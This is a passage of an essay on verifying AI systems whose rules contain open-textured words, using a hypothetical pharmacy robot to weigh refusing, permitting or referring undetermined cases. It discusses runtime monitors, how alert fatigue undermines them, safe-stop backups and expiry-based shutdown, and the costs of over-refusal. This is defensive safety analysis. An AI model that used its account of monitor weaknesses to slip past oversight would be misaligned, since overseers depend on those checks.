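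In the pharmacy example, no value of the variable *item* fitted the capsules of yeast that make morphine inside the patient. Suppose the engineers add the value "other" and make Controlled undetermined for it. A handover is illegal if the robot hands over a controlled item and the recipient has no prescription for it. If the patient has a prescription for the capsules, handing them over is therefore not illegal. Otherwise, the verdict is undetermined.

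| The patient has | Controlled | Prescribed | Illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a prescription for the capsules | undetermined | true | false |
| no prescription | undetermined | false | undetermined |
| a prescription for morphine | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |

The robot can immediately give the capsules to the patient who has a prescription for them, because doing so is legal whether or not the capsules are controlled.

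The patient with a prescription for morphine seems to deserve the same treatment. If the capsules count as morphine, the prescription covers them, and if they don't, they aren't controlled. Kleene's rules still return "unknown" because they don't record that both predicates depend on the same question. *Generalized Model Checking* (2000), which deals with incomplete models of computer systems, introduces a method that returns "unknown" only if two ways of completing the model give different answers. By that standard the handover is legal, provided that the engineers tie both predicates to a single condition, "counts as morphine". But the hospital may want to answer the question differently for each predicate. It could lock the capsules up as morphine, yet refuse to fill a morphine prescription with them because nobody knows how much the yeast will produce.

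An "always" requirement is more easily left undetermined, because one undetermined handover makes the whole day undetermined even if the other 999 are legal. Suppose the model gives a one in 20,000 chance of a day with a definite violation, and a one in 100 chance of a day with no definite violation but at least one undetermined handover. The chance of a violation could then be anywhere from 0.005% to 1.005%, depending on how somebody later rules on the undetermined handovers. The hospital's ceiling of 0.01% is inside that range, so the verifier can neither pass the robot nor fail it.

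Engineers can find this out with an existing verifier, since *Generalized Model Checking* also shows that a three-valued check reduces to two ordinary ones. In the pharmacy, they would run the verifier twice, first counting every undetermined handover as illegal and then counting every one as legal. If the two runs disagree, the answer is "undetermined".

Computer scientists mostly use a third truth value for missing information. In *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, Bruns and Godefroid use it to mean "unknown whether true or false", because the model leaves out part of the system. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a verdict "inconclusive" when a run has not finished. After 400 legal handovers, for example, a monitor cannot yet report that the robot obeyed the rule all day, because the next handover might break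 it. A fuller model or a few more hours would resolve these doubts, but would not resolve an undetermined case. A monitor should therefore report undetermined cases under a separate label, so that staff do not wait for information that will never come.

### Refuse, permit or ask

When a handover is undetermined, the robot can treat it as a violation and refuse, treat it as permitted, or ask a pharmacist. The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 100 undetermined handovers, the hospital would on reflection forbid 5 and allow 95. The penalty for handing over a drug the hospital would have forbidden is 100 points. The penalty for refusing one it would have allowed is 4 points if the patient can wait and 40 if the need is urgent. The penalty for asking is 1 point if the patient can wait and 10 if the need is urgent. Assume the pharmacist always decides as the hospital would on reflection.

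| Policy | Cost if patients can wait | Cost if the need is urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 95 × 4 = 380 | 95 × 40 = 3,800 |
| Permit | 5 × 100 = 500 | 5 × 100 = 500 |
| Refer to a pharmacist | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 10 = 1,000 |

Asking is cheapest when patients can wait. In urgent cases, permitting is cheapest and refusing costs more than seven times as much.

If nobody is available to ask, the choice depends on the share q of such handovers that the hospital would forbid. With h as the cost of a wrong handover and r as the cost of a wrong refusal, refusing is better when

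(1 − q) × r < q × h

On these numbers, q has to be above about 4% if patients can wait and above about 29% if they can't. q is a forecast of a decision that somebody will eventually make, so unlike the weight on a reading of "harm", it can turn out to be right or wrong. But the first case of its kind has no earlier rulings to base a forecast on.

Refusing is the right default when a mistake would do enormous harm and a refusal would do little. If a DNA synthesiser refuses a doubtful order, a laboratory loses a few days, whereas filling the order could create a new pathogen. With h at 100,000 instead of 100, refusing is far better than permitting in both columns of the table.

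### Where stopping does harm

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling an AI system when there are signs that its world model is wrong, but they recognise that stopping isn't always safe. Their example is a self-driving car, whose controller can't be safely disabled while the car is moving. Similarly, if a hospital robot freezes while holding the adrenaline for a patient having a severe allergic reaction, the patient may die.

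Asking for help can also fail, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The outage affected nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and had its cars pull over.

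Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the company had about 1,000 of these taxis in the city and that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. It warned that in an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block the emergency services. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the taxis were blocking one another, and that this is hard to untangle if the operator treats each car as independent. Parking is therefore a safe state for one car but not for several hundred on crowded streets.

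The table of costs has the same flaw because it assigns each referral a fixed value. A pharmacist who needs three minutes per referral can answer 20 in an hour. If 60 arrive evenly over an hour, the last patient waits about two hours.

Waymo had a rule for dark signals, so none of this involved open texture, but undetermined cases are also likely to arrive in clusters. Once doctors start to prescribe the yeast capsules, every prescription for them raises the same question. The robot should therefore refer the question once, listing all the waiting patients, rather than for each handover. Waymo is taking a similar approach by giving its whole fleet information about regional power cuts, which should reduce individual cars' need to request help.

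For systems that can't simply stop, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup controller with a smaller specification. In their example of a self-driving car, the full rulebook applies in situations the designers modelled, and the backup follows a core set of safety rules in other situations. A system can have several levels of backup, each relying on weaker assumptions about the surroundings than the one before.

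The pharmacy's backup might continue the treatments a doctor approved yesterday for 24 hours, dispense nothing new, and unlock the emergency cupboard for the nurses. It can follow these rules without evaluating Harmed. The rules would work much better for a patient who has been on the ward for a week than for one who arrived ten minutes ago and has no approved treatment to continue.

### Noticing the case

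These policies apply only if the predicate returns "undetermined". It did so for the yeast because the engineers had added a catch-all value to the variable item. The contented patient has ordinary values for every variable, so Harmed returns "false" and the robot does not refer the case.

Engineers could add a monitor that checks for problems while the robot works. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes monitors that observe a running system step by step and raise an alarm when it breaks a specification, even without a model of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors to check the assumptions behind the world model as well. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a car tested in good visibility. On the road, it has to keep checking whether visibility is still good enough and work out how any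 change affects safety. Zou adds that today's world models often leave such assumptions outside the model, so somebody has to write them down before a monitor can check them.

Recent evidence on how well machines recognise unfamiliar situations is mixed. Waymo's cars apparently had little trouble recognising dark traffic signals, though this is the company's own account and its engineers had prepared for them. In 2025, the robot arm that Nakamura and colleagues trained not to spill sweets did worse when the bags were stiffer than those it was trained on. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many learned models are "prone to being confidently incorrect in novel situations". Neither the cars nor the arm faced a case in which the right classification was open, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether a system can detect such a case.

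Detection is harder because undetermined cases are rare. Suppose one handover in 10,000 is undetermined, and a detector flags 99% of those but also 1% of ordinary handovers. The pharmacist then receives about 100 false alarms for every real case, or about ten false alarms a day at 1,000 handovers a day. After a few weeks, the pharmacist may well approve everything without looking. The 99% figure is also optimistic, because engineers can't collect a test set of cases that nobody has imagined. They could approximate one with historical data, for example by building a detector from birth records that predate egg donation and testing whether it flags the first child with two candidates for "mother".

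A monitor for open texture would detect failed presuppositions. Engineers would list the features that normally occur together for each predicate, and the monitor would flag cases where they separate. For "human", these might be a human genome, a human body and human behaviour. Brain tissue in a dish has only the genome, so the monitor would flag it even if every prediction about the tissue came true. For "harm", the list might contain bodily damage, suffering and the frustration of what the patient wanted before treatment. The monitor would then flag the contentment drug, but only if the hospital asks patients before treatment what they want and puts the answers in the model.

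Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time. When the period ends, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Shorter periods are also easier to verify. An expiry date gives the hospital a regular occasion to look for cases that no monitor flagged, though it doesn't detect anything by itself. Suppose pharmacists read a random 50 of each week's 7,000 handovers, and 1% of the handovers involve the contentment drug. They have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one of these in the first week, and about 87% within four weeks. They would still have to recognise the case as odd, even though the patient would be cheerful and in good health.

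### Who decides, and how the ruling enters the specification

Who should settle an unclear case depends on the word in question. A pharmacist can keep the yeast capsules in the cupboard tonight, but only the law can make them a controlled substance. Whether a treatment harms a patient depends largely on what that patient wants. No institution is responsible for deciding whether brain tissue counts as human for a hospital's purposes. It also makes sense to separate the decision about one patient from the ruling that binds the robot in future, so that a tired pharmacist on a night shift does not set policy for every hospital that uses the software.

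The system could also decide for itself. *How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (2021) argues that an AI system should follow the interpretation of an open-textured rule that has the best-supported arguments, roughly those least open to rebuttal. This avoids the queue, and it may be the only option when the patient cannot wait and nobody answers. But in an undetermined case, established use and the facts favour neither side, so the arguments have to draw on something else, such as the purpose of the rule, which the House of Lords relied on when it decided that a cloned embryo was an embryo. A hospital could accept the system's decision for one urgent handover and have a person review it in the morning, without treating it as a ruling for the next patient.

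The three repairs that Shapiro and Roberts list for words like "mother" each have a counterpart in a formal specification.

| Repair | Change to the specification | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the case | The predicate gets a definite value | The capsules are controlled |
| Let the word divide | One predicate becomes two, and each rule has to state which it uses | The capsules are controlled for storage but not for handover |
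| Coin a new term | The ontology gains a category with rules of its own | "Drug-producing organism", which only a specialist may prescribe |

A programmer can decide the case with one line of code. Giving the word different meanings in different rules is much more work for a programmer than for a speaker, because a formal symbol can't change its meaning with the context. Somebody has to go through every rule that uses it. This can also undo earlier conclusions. If the capsules count as morphine under the rules on controlled drugs but not under the rules on prescriptions, handing them to the patient with a morphine prescription is now illegal.

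Rulings can also accumulate. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, proposes specifying principles for AI systems the way courts specify laws, by applying them to cases. When a person endorses a principle such as fairness, a language model generates examples of it in different circumstances, and the person marks the ones that match what they meant. Researchers then look for cases on which people agree even though they chose different principles. Caputo takes this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements". For example, two pharmacists who define harm differently might agree that the robot should not hand over the contentment drug without a doctor present, and the robot can follow that ruling without a shared definition of harm.

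Caputo's proposal is untested. As Caputo acknowledges, language models may tend to generate examples near the core of a word's meaning, so it is unclear how to make them cover the rest. Such a list would lack the unforeseen cases that make open texture a problem. Precedent is more useful after a strange case has turned up, when it can stop later rulings from contradicting earlier ones.

On a common account of precedent, a later court may narrow an earlier rule by adding an exception, but the narrowed rule must still give the same result in the earlier cases. Programmers do the equivalent in regression testing, where they rerun all the old tests after every change. A hospital could store each ruling as a test. Suppose it first decides that the yeast capsules are controlled, and adopts the rule that any organism that makes a controlled drug inside the body is controlled. A year later, a probiotic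 turns out to make a trace of morphine too small to have any effect. The hospital can narrow the rule to organisms that make an effective amount, because the capsules would still count as controlled. Exempting all living organisms would fail the old test.

This requires a record of which version of a predicate was in force, who changed it and which proofs relied on it. ARIA has asked research teams in its Safeguarded AI programme for languages in which people can keep world models, specifications and proof certificates under version control and update them with small patches. An inspector could then find out which definition of "controlled" the robot was using on the day of an accident, and see when two hospitals had patched the word differently.

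### Does every repair void the proof?

A critic could object that repairing the predicate defeats the purpose of a proof, because the certificate covered the old predicate and the robot now has to satisfy a new one. The new wording will also have gaps.

The first complaint is too strong, because designers can arrange for many proofs to survive. Let V be the set of states in which the robot has definitely made an illegal handover on its own authority, and N the set in which such a handover is undetermined. Suppose the verifier has shown that

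P(the robot reaches V or N) < 10⁻⁴

A ruling on the undetermined cases moves some states from N into V and clears the others. The new set of violations, V′, is contained in V and N together, so the chance of reaching it is still below one in ten thousand. The hospital can therefore rule either way on the capsules without redoing the proof. This is a simple case of a general relation that Bruns and Godefroid work out, in which a definite answer about a less complete model remains correct when somebody fills in the gaps. The drawback is that the robot must almost never hand over an undetermined item without a person's approval.

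The proof isn't guaranteed to survive other repairs. If the hospital forbids something that the predicate had definitely permitted, the new violations may lie outside V and N. Adding a term changes the ontology, so the proof survives only if the new model refines the old one. Otherwise the engineers have to rerun the verifier, and the repaired rule may be impossible for any useful robot to satisfy.

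The complaint about new gaps is correct. After the hospital has ruled on organisms that make a controlled drug, somebody could engineer one that makes a harmless compound which the patient's liver turns into morphine. This would not trouble Shapiro and Roberts, who think that deciding every possible case in advance is hard and not particularly helpful, and that language can change when a new case comes up.

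This answer works well for the drug rule. New drugs appear slowly enough for chemists to track, a hospital can refuse an unfamiliar capsule for a few days, and most mistakes affect one patient at a time. The answer is weaker where a single mistake could be catastrophic, because the repair would come too late. It also assumes that somebody notices the new case. Speakers notice when a word stops fitting because they are trying to use it. But if the pharmacy's model has no variable for what patients used to want, the robot can hand out the contentment drug for years without anyone noticing the problem, because every patient will report being satisfied.
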